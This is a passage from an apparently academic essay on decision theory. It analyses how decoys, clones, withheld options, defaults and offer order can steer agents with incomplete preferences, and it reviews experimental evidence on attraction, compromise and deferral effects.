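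A supplier that wants to sell a to an agent choosing between a and b can use the same mechanism by adding e. Nobody has to buy e, but it must be a real option, because its high score under model 1 increases the regret of choosing b. If e scores 0 under model 2, it moves the agent from b to a only if it scores above 9 and below 16 under model 1. At 9 or less, b's larger regret is no greater than a's, and above 16 the agent chooses e.

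A dominated decoy cannot raise the best score on the menu under any model, because the option that dominates it scores at least as high. Adding the decoy therefore leaves the other options' regrets unchanged. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, call this property independence of dominated alternatives. In their example, someone has $10 to spend on either one $10 lottery ticket or two $5 tickets, and the further option of burning the money should not influence the choice.

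Gulko and Leung propose a mirror image of regret that lacks this property. An option's safety under a model is its score minus the lowest score on the menu, and the agent picks the option with the highest minimum safety across the two models. Their motivating example is hunters chased by a bear, each of whom needs only to outrun the slowest. In {a, b}, each option is the worst under one model, so both have a minimum safety of 0. When the decoy a⁻ is added, a is no longer the worst under either model and its minimum safety rises to 1, while b's stays at 0. The decoy breaks a tie here, but Gulko and Leung also construct a menu on which a dominated option reverses a strict preference between two others.

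The six steps give different answers on four small menus.

| Selection step | {a, b} | {a, b, a⁻} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dominance | a or b | a | a, b or c | a, b or e |
| Borda count | a or b | a | a, b or c | a, b or e |
| Scores rescaled to the menu | a or b | a | a or b | b or e |
| Bargaining by rank | a or b | a | c | a |
| Maximin safety | a or b | a | c | a |
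| Minimax regret | b | b | c | a |

The Borda count gives every option 2 points on the last two menus, so it never favours the middle one. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove a similar limit for their full-rank rule, under which an option that ranks second on both attributes cannot receive more weight than both extremes. Rescaling scores the middle option below both extremes, since c totals 0.65 in {a, b, c} while a and b each total 1. By contrast, bargaining and safety respond to both a dominated decoy and an extreme, so a supplier can add either one to steer agents that use these rules.

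The partial dominance, bargaining and Borda count steps use only the order of scores within each model. The regret and safety steps compare score differences across models, so they need the models' scores to share a common unit. If all of model 1's scores doubled, minimax regret would pick a instead of b from {a, b}.

### Near-duplicates

An agent that chooses uniformly at random from its undominated options ignores dominated decoys and does not favour middle options. But a supplier can change the odds by adding near-duplicates of a that a does not dominate. Suppose it adds two, scoring (8.1, 2.9) and (7.9, 3.1). Each scores higher than a under one model and lower under the other, and neither dominates the other or b. Three of the four undominated options are now versions of a, so the chance of getting a version of a rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With n versions the chance is n/(n + 1), so nineteen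 versions bring it to 95%.

Exact copies work as well as near-copies, since options with equal scores do not dominate each other. Designers can easily build an agent that discards exact copies. To discard near-copies, the agent has to decide how close two options must be to count as one, and if it ignores small differences, it can lose its immunity to dominated decoys.

Voting theorists know this problem as cloning. Nicolaus Tideman opened his 1987 paper *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with an election he won at age twelve. He and a girl named Michelle were both nominated for class treasurer, so he nominated her best friend as well. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and the friend 11. Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the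 winner comes from that group.

If we treat the two models as voters, the variants of a are clones of a, and so is the decoy a⁻ in {a, b, a⁻}. Whether clones help or hurt depends on the rule. In Tideman's election, the clones split their supporters' votes and lost, whereas under random choice each clone adds another chance of winning. Under the Borda count, a clone helps an option most when both models rank the clone below it, as they do with a⁻. The variants scoring (8.1, 2.9) and (7.9, 3.1) only produce a four-way tie at 3 points each, though an agent that breaks the tie at random still picks a version of a three times in four. The variants don't change the choice under minimax regret, since b's maximum regret rises only from 4 to 4.1 and is still the smallest.

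### Experiments with people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. Their participants chose among options such as restaurants and lotteries. Adding a decoy that only one option dominated increased the share of people who chose that option. This violated *regularity*, the principle that adding an option should never raise the share of an existing one.

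Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published a typical decoy experiment in 1992. According to Gulko and Leung, 106 people chose between $6 and a Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people were also offered a second, unattractive pen. 2% took the second pen, and 46% took the Cross pen. With groups of this size, the ten-point difference could be due to chance. Gulko and Leung also cite reports of decoy effects in honeybees and grey jays, and of "phantom" decoys, remembered options that influence people's choices even though they are no longer available. Gerasimou's model does not allow for phantom decoys, because in it only available options affect the choice.

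Simonson predicted and tested the compromise effect in his 1989 paper *Choice Based on Reasons*. He argued that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify, and that both a dominated decoy and a middle position supply a justification. Products tended to gain share when they became the middle option. The decoy and compromise effects both tended to be stronger among participants who expected to have to justify their decisions to others.

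The attraction effect became standard in marketing courses and popular books, but many later attempts to replicate it failed. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that earlier experimenters had mostly found the effect by describing every product with a pair of numbers. Numbers were the only description in five of their own 38 studies, and four of these produced a significant attraction effect. In five more, a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, and two produced the effect. In another 27, people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly, and none produced it. Some of these 27 were attempts to repeat earlier studies with realistic products, including both of Simonson and Tversky's. The remaining study described quality only in words and also found no effect.

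Three of the experiments compared the formats directly, using the same options each time. The target is the option the decoy is meant to help.

| Choice | Participants | Format | Target's share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% chance of $197, or 28% chance of $516 (target) | 507 | numbers | 14% | 28% |
| | | probability wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 73% chance of $12, or 28% chance of $33 (target) | 791 | numbers | 21% | 37% |
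| | | probability wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Television for $503, or a lower-quality one for $350 (target) | 240 | numbers | 33% | 57% |
| | | pictures | 53% | 35% |

Sometimes the decoy seemed to put people off the option it resembled. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between regular cherry and grape lowered regular grape's share from 53% to 39%. In the one significant case among the 27 studies, a decoy named Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share of a bottled spring water from 70% to 52%. The drop for televisions shown in pictures did not recur when Frederick and colleagues asked 4,033 people browsing the web. In that sample, the numerical version produced an attraction effect only after they adjusted for random answers. The target's raw share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it.

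Yang and Lynn published similar doubts in the same year. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the failures were unsurprising. He argued that the effect is often absent when people care more about other features of the products, or are unlikely to notice that one option dominates another. He maintained that it often appears in properly designed studies, especially when price is one of the attributes. His argument may explain the failures with jelly beans and fruit, but it fits the gambles less well. Almost nobody chose the decoy in either format, which suggests that people recognised it as inferior. In a related study, participants also read the wheels accurately, estimating the 73% chance at 71% on average and the 28% chance at 28%.

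Reviews support a narrower claim about the attraction and compromise effects than the textbooks made. In *Where are the context effects?*, Cai and Pleskac combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations. They found that both effects reliably change an option's share relative to one rival, but only weakly influence its absolute share, the proportion of all participants who choose it. They also note that nearly all the studies use one particular arrangement of options.

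These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent chooses at random from {a, b, a⁻}, with chances proportional to rank points, and each model gives three points for first place, two for second and one for last. Option a then has 5 of the 12 points, b has 4 and a⁻ has 3. Adding a⁻ has put a ahead of b, when the two were level before, but it has also lowered a's chance of being chosen from 1/2 to 5/12, so a supplier that sells only a does not benefit from this decoy.

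A decoy's effect may also depend on the options' quality and price. Heath and Chatterjee's *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, a meta-analysis from 1995, found that decoys took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. Decoys changed relative shares in both cases, but they raised the target's absolute share only when the target was the higher-quality brand. This asymmetry has no counterpart in the example, because neither a nor b is the better product overall.

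Field evidence suggests that decoys have a small effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* analyses 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery shops. Shoppers favoured a wine more when it was both cheaper and of higher quality than other wines in the set, and the advantage grew with the share of wines that it dominated. Preference changed by about 1% overall, and by much less among frequent wine buyers. Because the wines were not randomly assigned to shelves, other differences between the sets could explain part of such a small effect.

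A small average effect may also hide large differences between people. *Attraction to similar options* reports an experiment in which 38 participants chose the target 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven participants differed significantly from 50%, and two of them avoided the target. A supplier that could identify the susceptible people would gain more from a decoy than one that showed it to everyone.

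People respond to near-duplicates differently from the agent that chooses at random. Cai and Pleskac's review also covers the *similarity effect*, in which a new option competes mainly with the one it resembles and so helps the dissimilar rival. In the example, a variant of option a would draw more people from a than from b. The supplier of both versions of a may still gain, because its total depends on how many people the variant draws from b.

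### Incomplete preferences or another cause

A rise in an option's absolute share is harder to reconcile with complete and fixed preferences than a rise in its relative share. Even if every buyer has such preferences, a new option can change relative shares by taking a larger proportion of one product's buyers than of the other's. It cannot raise an existing product's absolute share, because these buyers would not switch to an old option when a new one arrives. The results with numerical gambles are therefore evidence against complete and fixed preferences, provided that the decoy told people nothing new about the other gambles. The changes in relative share, which are the more reliable finding across studies, are much weaker evidence.

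Even a change in absolute shares does not imply gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent that rescales scores to the menu can rank every option on every menu, but its ranking depends on what else is available. In Ok, Ortoleva and Riella's theory, the agent has a complete utility ranking but fails to consider some of the options. An agent that finds a and b exactly equal might also use a decoy to break the tie.

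Replacing the rival b with a slightly better option, b⁺, can test the last of these explanations. An agent that had been indifferent now prefers b⁺ and has no tie to break. An agent using partial dominance still takes a from {a, b⁺, a⁻}, because b⁺ dominates neither a nor a⁻. The rescaling agent also takes a, by 1.14 to 1.00, so ruling out rescaling requires a decoy inside the existing ranges.

The second pair of gambles in Frederick and colleagues' experiments meets that requirement. The decoy offered a 28% chance of $30. Its chance was the same as the target's and its prize was between the other options' $12 and $33, so it widened neither range. When the gambles were presented as numbers, the target's share still rose by 16 points, compared with 14 points in the first pair, where the decoy's 23% chance did widen a range. Simple rescaling therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Frederick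 and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which doesn't involve gaps: a decoy adds a level to the attribute on which the target is better, and people tend to give more weight to attributes with more levels.

Partial dominance does not easily explain the effect of format. If people chose the target because it dominated another option, they should have chosen it whenever they noticed the dominance, and those shown probability wheels apparently did notice it. *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a preprint, finds that traditional rectangle stimuli produce only a weak effect, and that its size depends on how lopsided the decoy's losses are in pairwise comparisons. A count of pairwise wins, which the Borda method uses, would explain that dependence better than a simple test for dominance.

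The experiments most relevant to preference gaps vary how easily people can trade one attribute against another. *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) reports two online experiments with 954 adults, which found robust attraction and compromise effects when the attributes had no common measure. Preference gaps would produce this pattern, because people who lack an exchange rate between attributes have more undecided choices that a decoy can settle. But Hayes and colleagues had predicted it without assuming gaps, from a model in which the way attributes are presented changes what people attend to.

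*The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson, compared people who had to choose with people who could decline. Gerasimou reports that being able to decline strengthened the attraction effect, because many people declined when only the two original options were available, but people tended to choose the dominating option once a decoy was added. It weakened the compromise effect, because many people declined both with and without the extreme option. Gerasimou's deferring agent in the example likewise takes a once a⁻ is available but refuses both {a, c} and {a, b, c}.

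If the people who chose the middle option had thought it best, permission to decline should have made little difference. Some of them may have picked it only because they had to pick something, which is how an agent with gaps in its preferences and a habit of compromising would behave. Gerasimou puts the share of people who decline at 20% to 45% in studies of this kind. Most of these studies used hypothetical questions, although one laboratory experiment with real incentives also found people declining. People could also decline because they fear regretting a choice or want more time to think.

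## Removing options and setting the default

A dominated decoy affects the agent's choice only through the selection step, but removing options from the menu can change which options are undominated. The default can have an even larger effect. If the agent leaves its default only for an option that dominates it, whoever sets the default also determines which options the agent could end up with.

### Withholding options

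An agent that follows undominated choice may take a or b⁺ from {a, b, b⁺}, but not b, because b⁺ dominates it. If the supplier removes b⁺, b becomes acceptable, because a does not dominate it. A supplier that earns more from b than from b⁺ can therefore gain a chance of selling b by hiding b⁺, although the agent may still take a. By contraction, removing an option never makes an acceptable remaining option unacceptable.

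To be certain of selling x, the supplier must withhold every other option that x does not dominate. On a finite menu, every dominated option is dominated by some undominated one, so if x is the only undominated option, it dominates all the others. A supplier that has all seven options and wants to sell a must withhold a⁺, b⁺, b and c, but it can leave a⁻ and s on the menu. The agent then sees three options, of which only a is acceptable.

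An agent that follows the deferral rule takes x from exactly the same menus, but it reacts differently if the supplier withholds too little. From {a, a⁻, b}, an agent using undominated choice takes a or b, whereas a deferring agent takes nothing. The deferring agent would take a from {a, a⁻}, so withholding b gets it to take a. Someone who wants it to take nothing can add b or any other option incomparable with a. Neither move works on an agent with complete and stable preferences, because adding or removing an option it would not take never changes what it does.

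Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, describes the general pattern in which an agent takes x when only x is available and y when only y is available, but takes nothing from {x, y}. His example is a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. Schelling would happily have bought one if the shop had stocked only that one, so the bookseller would have made a sale by keeping the other in the stockroom.

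Choosing consistently does not protect the agent from being steered. Gerasimou proves that the deferral rule satisfies the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if the agent takes x and rejects y on one menu, it never takes y from a menu that contains x. The supplier can still sell the agent either a or b by hiding the other, because the axiom compares only menus from which the agent takes something.

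People may also defer for reasons other than gaps in their preferences. Gerasimou models two of these, unattractive options and overly complicated menus, and removing options would affect each differently. Suppose someone takes nothing from {a, a⁻, b}. If none of the options is good enough, removing some of them will not help. If the menu is too complicated, removing a⁻ might be enough to get them to choose. If they cannot compare a with b, removing a⁻ changes nothing, but removing b leads them to choose a.

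### How often people defer

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on deferral with real goods at the University of St Andrews. Participants saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets that could be made from five headsets with similar prices but features that were hard to compare. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant had to make a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 of a £7 payment in the first experiment and 50p of an £8 payment in the second.

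Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and these people deferred on about 12 of the 26 menus on average. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. But people deferred about as often in the second experiment, which offered no new information. They were also no more likely to defer on larger menus than on pairs, which counts against menu complexity as the main cause of deferral.

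Costa-Gomes and colleagues then compared two explanations of the deferring participants' decisions. The deferral rule with incomplete preferences fitted better than utility maximisation for 81% of them, and fitted 30% perfectly. Utility maximisation is easy to beat here, because it counts every deferral as a mistake. Some of the perfect fits may also be uninformative, since a person who always defers fits the rule without revealing any preference, and eight participants deferred on all or nearly all menus. In a more informative case, one participant took headset v from {v, w, y} and headset z from {z, w, y}, but took nothing from {v, z} or {v, w, y, z}. If a shop had hidden z from the four-headset menu, this person would probably have taken v.

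The experiments also suggest that forcing people to choose makes their choices less consistent. Among people who could defer, 71% never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference arose because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. Among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer, but only 47% when they could not. Among those who described themselves as decisive, the figures were 72% and 70%.

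It is less clear how many of these deferrals a supplier could have prevented by withholding options. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, and 58 of the 147 people who could defer and had passed a test of the instructions deferred on at least one of them, so reducing the menu to one option would not always have led them to choose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people because an inability to compare headsets cannot explain deferring when there is only one. The second experiment had no single-headset menus with which to identify such people. In both experiments, participants also knew that they would have to choose eventually, so deferring only postponed the choice.

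### The default as a decoy

If a default-keeping agent starts with s, which scores (2, 2), the supplier can move it to a, b or c by showing it only that option. If the default is a⁻, which scores (7, 2), no menu can move the agent to b or c, because both score lower than a⁻ under model 1. The agent can move only to a or a⁺.

The default can therefore act as a decoy. A supplier that wants to sell a but must also show b can make a⁻ the default. This rules out b, whereas adding a⁻ as an ordinary decoy only makes some selection steps favour a.

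Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok developed this idea into a general theory. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) proposed a theory that allows for a bias towards the current option and includes standard choice theory as a special case. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013) starts from weaker assumptions. In its model, an agent with no default chooses the option with the highest utility on the menu S. When the default is x, the agent chooses the option with the highest utility in S ∩ Q(x), where Q(x) contains x and the other options that the agent is willing to consider when it has x. The agent never moves from x if Q(x) contains only x, and the default has no effect if Q(x) contains every option.

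A stronger assumption gives these sets more structure. If the agent would choose y from a menu when x is the default, it must choose only y from that menu when y is the default. When the number of options is finite, Masatlioglu and Ok show that such an agent acts as if it scored options on a list of criteria, considered only those at least as good as the default on every criterion, and chose the one with the highest total score. This is the default-keeping rule, with the total score used to select among the options that remain.

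If the criteria are the two models, making a⁻ the default moves this agent from b to a, as making it the reference point does in Ok, Ortoleva and Riella's theory. But a supplier who sets the default also sets the reference point, and so doesn't have to infer it from the agent's choices. With s as the default, the agent still chooses b, because s rules out no options.

In this theory, a default that is worse than every other option has no effect on the choice. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of someone who has job offers in Boston and San Diego and would otherwise be homeless. The prospect of homelessness should not affect which offer the person takes. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Masatlioglu and Neslihan Uler in which between 75% and 85% of participants followed this principle. But they also say it might fail for someone who already works in New York and is certain to leave.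 That person may still compare both offers with the New York job and favour one because of it, in which case the default would influence the choice without ruling out either offer.

There is good evidence that people tend to keep their defaults. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, found this in experiments and in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programmes. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Masatlioglu and Ok describe, about half the participants who started with neither of two goods chose the first, but about 90% of those who started with the first kept it. These results do not show that people keep the default because they cannot compare it with the alternatives, since inattention or a dislike of losses could produce the same behaviour. The studies also did not test whether a default such as a⁻ steers people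 who leave it towards a.

### The supplier's best offer

Suppose a supplier controls which options a default-keeping agent sees. Let d be the default and v(x) the value of option x to the supplier. The supplier does best by finding the option with the highest v(x) among d and the available options that dominate d. If that option is d, the supplier offers nothing else. Otherwise, it offers only the option it found, and the agent accepts.

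In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyse a similar problem with voters in place of models. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or get an amount set by law. The official wants the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept. If we require every voter to accept and replace the size of the budget with v, the official's problem becomes the supplier's problem.

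The official's power comes from the fallback. Suppose a voter wants the district to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is $6 million, the voter will accept any budget up to $14 million. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million, twice the preferred amount. Romer and Rosenthal therefore suggested that "zero-base budgeting", a reform meant to cut waste by making agencies justify their whole budget from zero, could increase spending where agencies control the proposals. They also predicted that Oregon school districts with a low fallback would spend more, but had not yet tested this. State law tied each district's fallback to its spending in 1916.

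Romer and Rosenthal prove that making the fallback worse for some voters and better for none never reduces the budget the official can get. The same holds when an option can replace the default only if it is better according to every model. If default d dominates default d′, then every option that dominates d also dominates d′. With default d′, a supplier can therefore sell everything it could sell with default d, as well as d itself. For example, if it earns 5 from selling c and 3 from selling a, it can sell c when the default is s but only a when the default is a⁻.

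The best default for the supplier depends on whether it also controls the menu. If it can show one option and hide the rest, it does best with a poor default such as s, because almost anything is an improvement on s. If it wants to sell a and cannot hide b, it does better with a⁻. In Romer and Rosenthal's theory, an official makes the offer, but the law sets the fallback. A company that writes both the offer and the terms that apply if the customer does nothing has more power than that official.

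### What the default guarantees

The default-keeping rule guarantees that no model ever scores the outcome below the default. Suppose the agent starts with d and accepts a series of offers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, keeping each option until it accepts the next. Each option dominates the one before it, so for every model i,

uᵢ(d) ≤ uᵢ(x₁) ≤ uᵢ(x₂) ≤ … ≤ uᵢ(xₙ),

where uᵢ(x) is the score that model i gives to x. If the agent has moved at all, at least one model also scores the final option higher than d. The final option therefore dominates d, and the supplier could have moved the agent there with a single offer. Repeated offers cannot reach anything that a single offer could not.

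Agents that follow undominated choice have no such guarantee. If such an agent has b and is offered a in exchange, it may accept, even though its score under model 2 falls from 8 to 3. A deferring agent is safe from this loss only if it includes what it already has on the menu. If it has b but compares only a and a⁻, it takes a and suffers the same loss.

The guarantee also depends on transitivity. Suppose the agent that ignores one-point differences has a default that scores (2, 4). It would refuse a direct offer of (6, 2), because a two-point loss under model 2 is large enough to count. But it would accept (4, 3) and then (6, 2), since each step loses only one point under model 2. It would then be two points below its default under that model. Masatlioglu and Ok's more general theory allows this behaviour, because y can be in Q(x) and x in Q(z) while y is not in Q(z), but their stronger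 assumption excludes it.

Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study the guarantee as a standard of rationality in its own right. They require only that the agent end up with something at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. Game theorists call this requirement individual rationality. An agent that was indifferent between all options would satisfy it whatever it did, so they rule out ties between different options. An observer can then detect a violation if the agent exchanges x for y on one occasion and y for x on another. Bossert and Suzumura also prove that if preferences without cycles can explain an agent's exchanges as never making it worse off, so can a complete and transitive ranking. Such exchanges therefore cannot show whether the agent's preferences are incomplete.

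The guarantee does not determine how the models share the gain. The next table shows what happens when the default is s and the supplier shows only one other option.

| Option shown | Gain under model 1 | Gain under model 2 | Still within reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a⁺ | 7 | 1 | nothing |
| a | 6 | 1 | a⁺ |
| a⁻ | 5 | 0 | a⁺, a |
| b⁺ | 2 | 7 | nothing |
| b | 2 | 6 | b⁺ |
| c | 3 | 3 | nothing |

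All six offers satisfy the guarantee, and the agent accepts any of them. If model 1 represents cost and model 2 represents safety, the supplier decides whether the improvement is nearly all in cost, nearly all in safety, or equal in both. The supplier can also leave the agent with a⁻ when a would have been better under both models. If the supplier could also offer an option scoring (2.1, 2), the agent would accept that too, though it would gain almost nothing under either model. The official in Romer and Rosenthal's theory similarly raises the budget until the decisive voter is barely willing to accept it.

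The guarantee also depends on the default. If the supplier can replace a⁻ with s before making any offers, the guarantee under model 1 falls from 7 to 2.

Additional offers can improve the agent's position, but each one it accepts reduces the options it can reach later. Once the agent moves from s to a⁻, it will refuse b, b⁺ and c as long as it keeps a⁻ or something better. The supplier can then show every remaining option without risk that the agent will choose one of those three.

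## Offering options one at a time

A default-keeping agent gives up what it has only for something that dominates it. If it starts with nothing and sees the options one at a time, the first option becomes its default. It compares each later option with the one it holds, and takes whatever it holds at the end of the list. If a, b and c arrive in that order and neither b nor c dominates a, the agent takes a. A supplier that chooses the order therefore also chooses the default.

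An agent might work this way because it can remember only one option. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, describes a decision maker who has a single memory cell and at each step must either keep the stored option or overwrite it. He cites an argument by Yuval Salant that no other choice procedure needs so little memory. Xiaosheng Mu studied the version for incomplete preferences, first as a procedure for voting on amendments, in *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (2019), and later under the title *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (2021). In both papers, the decision maker keeps the current option whenever the next one is incomparable to it.

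### Which options the order can select

If the supplier shows every option on a finite menu exactly once and the agent's preferences are transitive, the agent always ends with an undominated option. The supplier can choose which undominated option that is by showing it first.

To prove the first part, let f be the option the agent ends with. Each option it took up dominates the one it held before, so by transitivity f dominates every other option it ever held. Now suppose that some option y on the menu dominates f. If y came first, the agent held it. If y came later, it dominated whatever the agent was holding at the time, so the agent swapped to it. Either way the agent held y, so f dominates y. But two options cannot dominate each other, so nothing on the menu dominates f. The second part holds because an agent that starts with an undominated option is never offered one that dominates it,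 and so keeps the option it has.

A supplier that controls the order can therefore get the agent to take any undominated option, but no others. On {a, b, c}, it can sell any of the three. It can sell a while still showing all the options, whereas to guarantee that sale by withholding options, it would have to hide both b and c. On {a, b, b⁺}, it can sell a or b⁺ but never b. The two orders that begin with a end with a, and the other four end with b⁺, because an agent that starts with b refuses a and accepts b⁺.

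The supplier has less power if it can't choose the first option, because the agent can then end only with that option or one that dominates it. If the first option is s, the supplier can still sell any one of a⁺, b⁺ or c from the full menu by showing that option second. If the first option is a⁻, the agent will end with a⁺ whatever order the other options come in.

The supplier must also show the whole list. If it stops after the first two options of the list (b, a, b⁺), the agent is left with b, which is undominated among the options the agent has seen but dominated by b⁺ on the full menu.

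Even a random order can favour an option. If a and b⁺ arrive in random order, the agent takes each half the time. Adding b, which b⁺ dominates, raises the chance of b⁺ to 2/3, because the agent now ends with b⁺ whenever either version of b comes first. So b works as a decoy, even though adding it doesn't change which options are undominated. With all seven options in random order, the first one other than s determines whether the agent ends with a⁺, b⁺ or c. Their chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, in proportion to the number of versions of a, b and c on the menu.

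This decoy effect depends on the agent comparing options as they arrive. Such an agent takes b⁺ from (b, a, b⁺). An agent that reads the whole list and then takes the first undominated option would ignore b and take a.

The guarantee also fails without transitivity. The agent that ignores one-point differences prefers (6, 2) to (4, 3) and (4, 3) to (2, 4), but has no preference between (6, 2) and (2, 4). If the supplier shows (2, 4), then (6, 2), then (4, 3), the agent refuses (6, 2) and accepts (4, 3). It ends with (4, 3) even though it was offered (6, 2), which it prefers. Majority voting can also produce intransitive preferences, and it gives whoever sets the order even more power.

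### What an observer can infer

Mu characterises all the choices such an agent can make, and all the preferences that could explain a given set of choices. An observer often cannot narrow these preferences down to one. If the agent swaps x for y, then y dominates x. If it keeps x, then either x dominates y or the two are incomparable. An observer who always sees x offered before y never learns whether the agent would have swapped y for x.

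The next table shows what the agent takes from each menu when the options always arrive in the same order, skipping any that aren't on the menu. The last column gives a complete ranking that would explain the choices.

| Order | {a, b} | {a, b⁺} | {b, b⁺} | {a, b, b⁺} | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, b⁺ | a | a | b⁺ | a | a, b⁺, b |
| b, b⁺, a | b | b⁺ | b⁺ | b⁺ | b⁺, b, a |
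| b, a, b⁺ | b | a | b⁺ | b⁺ | none |

In the first two rows, the agent looks like an ordinary maximiser with a definite preference between a and b. Of the six possible orders, only the one in the third row reveals the gap in its preferences. There the agent takes b over a, a over b⁺, and b⁺ over b, the pattern that complete and stable preferences cannot produce. A supplier that always shows its favourite option first steers the agent and also leaves a record in which the agent seems to have wanted that option all along.

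Yildiz considers an observer who does not know the order and tries to reconstruct it from the agent's choices. In his model, the agent may compare pairs in any way. From the choices in the third row, this observer could infer that b⁺ came last, but not whether a or b came first. If the agent's preferences are also transitive, the observer can infer that b came first. If a had come first, the choice of b from {a, b} would mean that b dominates a. By transitivity, b⁺ would then dominate a too, which contradicts the choice of a from {a, b⁺}.

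Keeping the first option can also come from attachment. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) describes a procedure in which the agent has a single utility function u and adds a bonus s(y) to whatever option y it is holding, so it swaps y for x only if u(x) > u(y) + s(y). On many lists, this agent behaves like one with gaps in its preferences, but four offers can distinguish them. The agent in the example swaps a for a⁺ and b for b⁺, refuses b⁺ when it holds a, and refuses a⁺ when it holds b. For the attached agent, swapping a for a⁺ requires that u(a⁺) exceed u(a) + s(a), and refusing b⁺ while holding a requires that u(b⁺) not exceed that sum, so u(a⁺) must be greater than u(b⁺). The other two responses require that u(b⁺) be greater than u(a⁺), so no set of bonuses can produce all four.

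### Dividing the list

Rubinstein and Salant study a general agent that chooses one option D(L) from every list L. Their main condition, *partition independence*, is the counterpart for lists of Plott's path independence. It requires that for any two lists L₁ and L₂ with no options in common,

D(⟨L₁, L₂⟩) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)),

where ⟨L₁, L₂⟩ is the first list followed by the second. The agent must make the same choice from the whole list as it would by choosing from each part and then between the two winners. Rubinstein and Salant prove that this is equivalent to a second condition, that deleting an option the agent doesn't choose never changes its choice.

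They also prove that an agent satisfies partition independence if and only if it has a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and, within each group of tied options, always takes the first or always takes the last. Their theorem covers the *satisficer*, Herbert Simon's model of someone who takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016) applies the satisficing and one-at-a-time rules to shoppers facing a shelf, and notes that order affects both. But a satisficer can fare worse. If anything better than s is good enough, it will take a⁻ when a⁻ comes first, even if a⁺ is next.

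An agent with gaps in its preferences generally violates partition independence. It takes b⁺ from the list (b, a, b⁺). But if the supplier splits the list into (b) and (a, b⁺), the agent takes b from the first part and a from the second. If the supplier then offers b followed by a, the agent keeps b. A supplier that can run separate rounds can therefore get the agent to choose a dominated option with certainty. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because in the final round the agent neither holds b⁺ nor is offered it.

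Rubinstein and Salant treat two options as equally good when the agent takes whichever comes first. Under partition independence, this relation is transitive. It isn't transitive for the agent here, which takes whichever comes first from a and b, and from a and b⁺, but takes b⁺ over b in either order. A small improvement breaks a tie but not a gap in preferences, and an agent that compares options one at a time violates partition independence wherever that difference shows up. Rubinstein and Salant also prove that partition independence holds exactly when, for every probability distribution over orders, adding an option never raises another's chance of being chosen. Here, adding b raises the chance of b⁺ being chosen from 1/2 to 2/3.

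### Tossing a coin in each round

An agent facing an incomparable pair could toss a fair coin instead of keeping its current option, while still taking a dominating option whenever there is one. If the agent sees the whole menu at once, this rule gives every undominated option an equal chance. The supplier can still influence the outcome by splitting the menu into two rounds, with the winner of the first going on to the second.

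| How the supplier shows {a, b, b⁺} | a | b | b⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {b, b⁺} first, then a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {a, b} first, then b⁺ | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| {a, b⁺} first, then b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the third row, a must win two tosses, against b in the first round and b⁺ in the second. If b survives the first round, b⁺ wins automatically. A supplier of b⁺ therefore raises the chance that b⁺ is chosen from 1/2 to 3/4 by letting b go first.

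In the last row, the agent may end with b even though it has seen b⁺, which dominates b. Half the time, the first toss leaves the agent with a instead of b⁺. It then compares b only with a and chooses b half the time, so it ends with b with probability 1/4. This probability rises if the supplier shows more options between b⁺ and b that are incomparable with both. If the order is b⁺, a, c, b, the agent still has b⁺ after two tosses with probability 1/4. Otherwise it has a or c and switches to b half the time, so it ends with b with probability 3/8. With m such options in between, the probability is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)/2, which approaches 1/2 as m grows.

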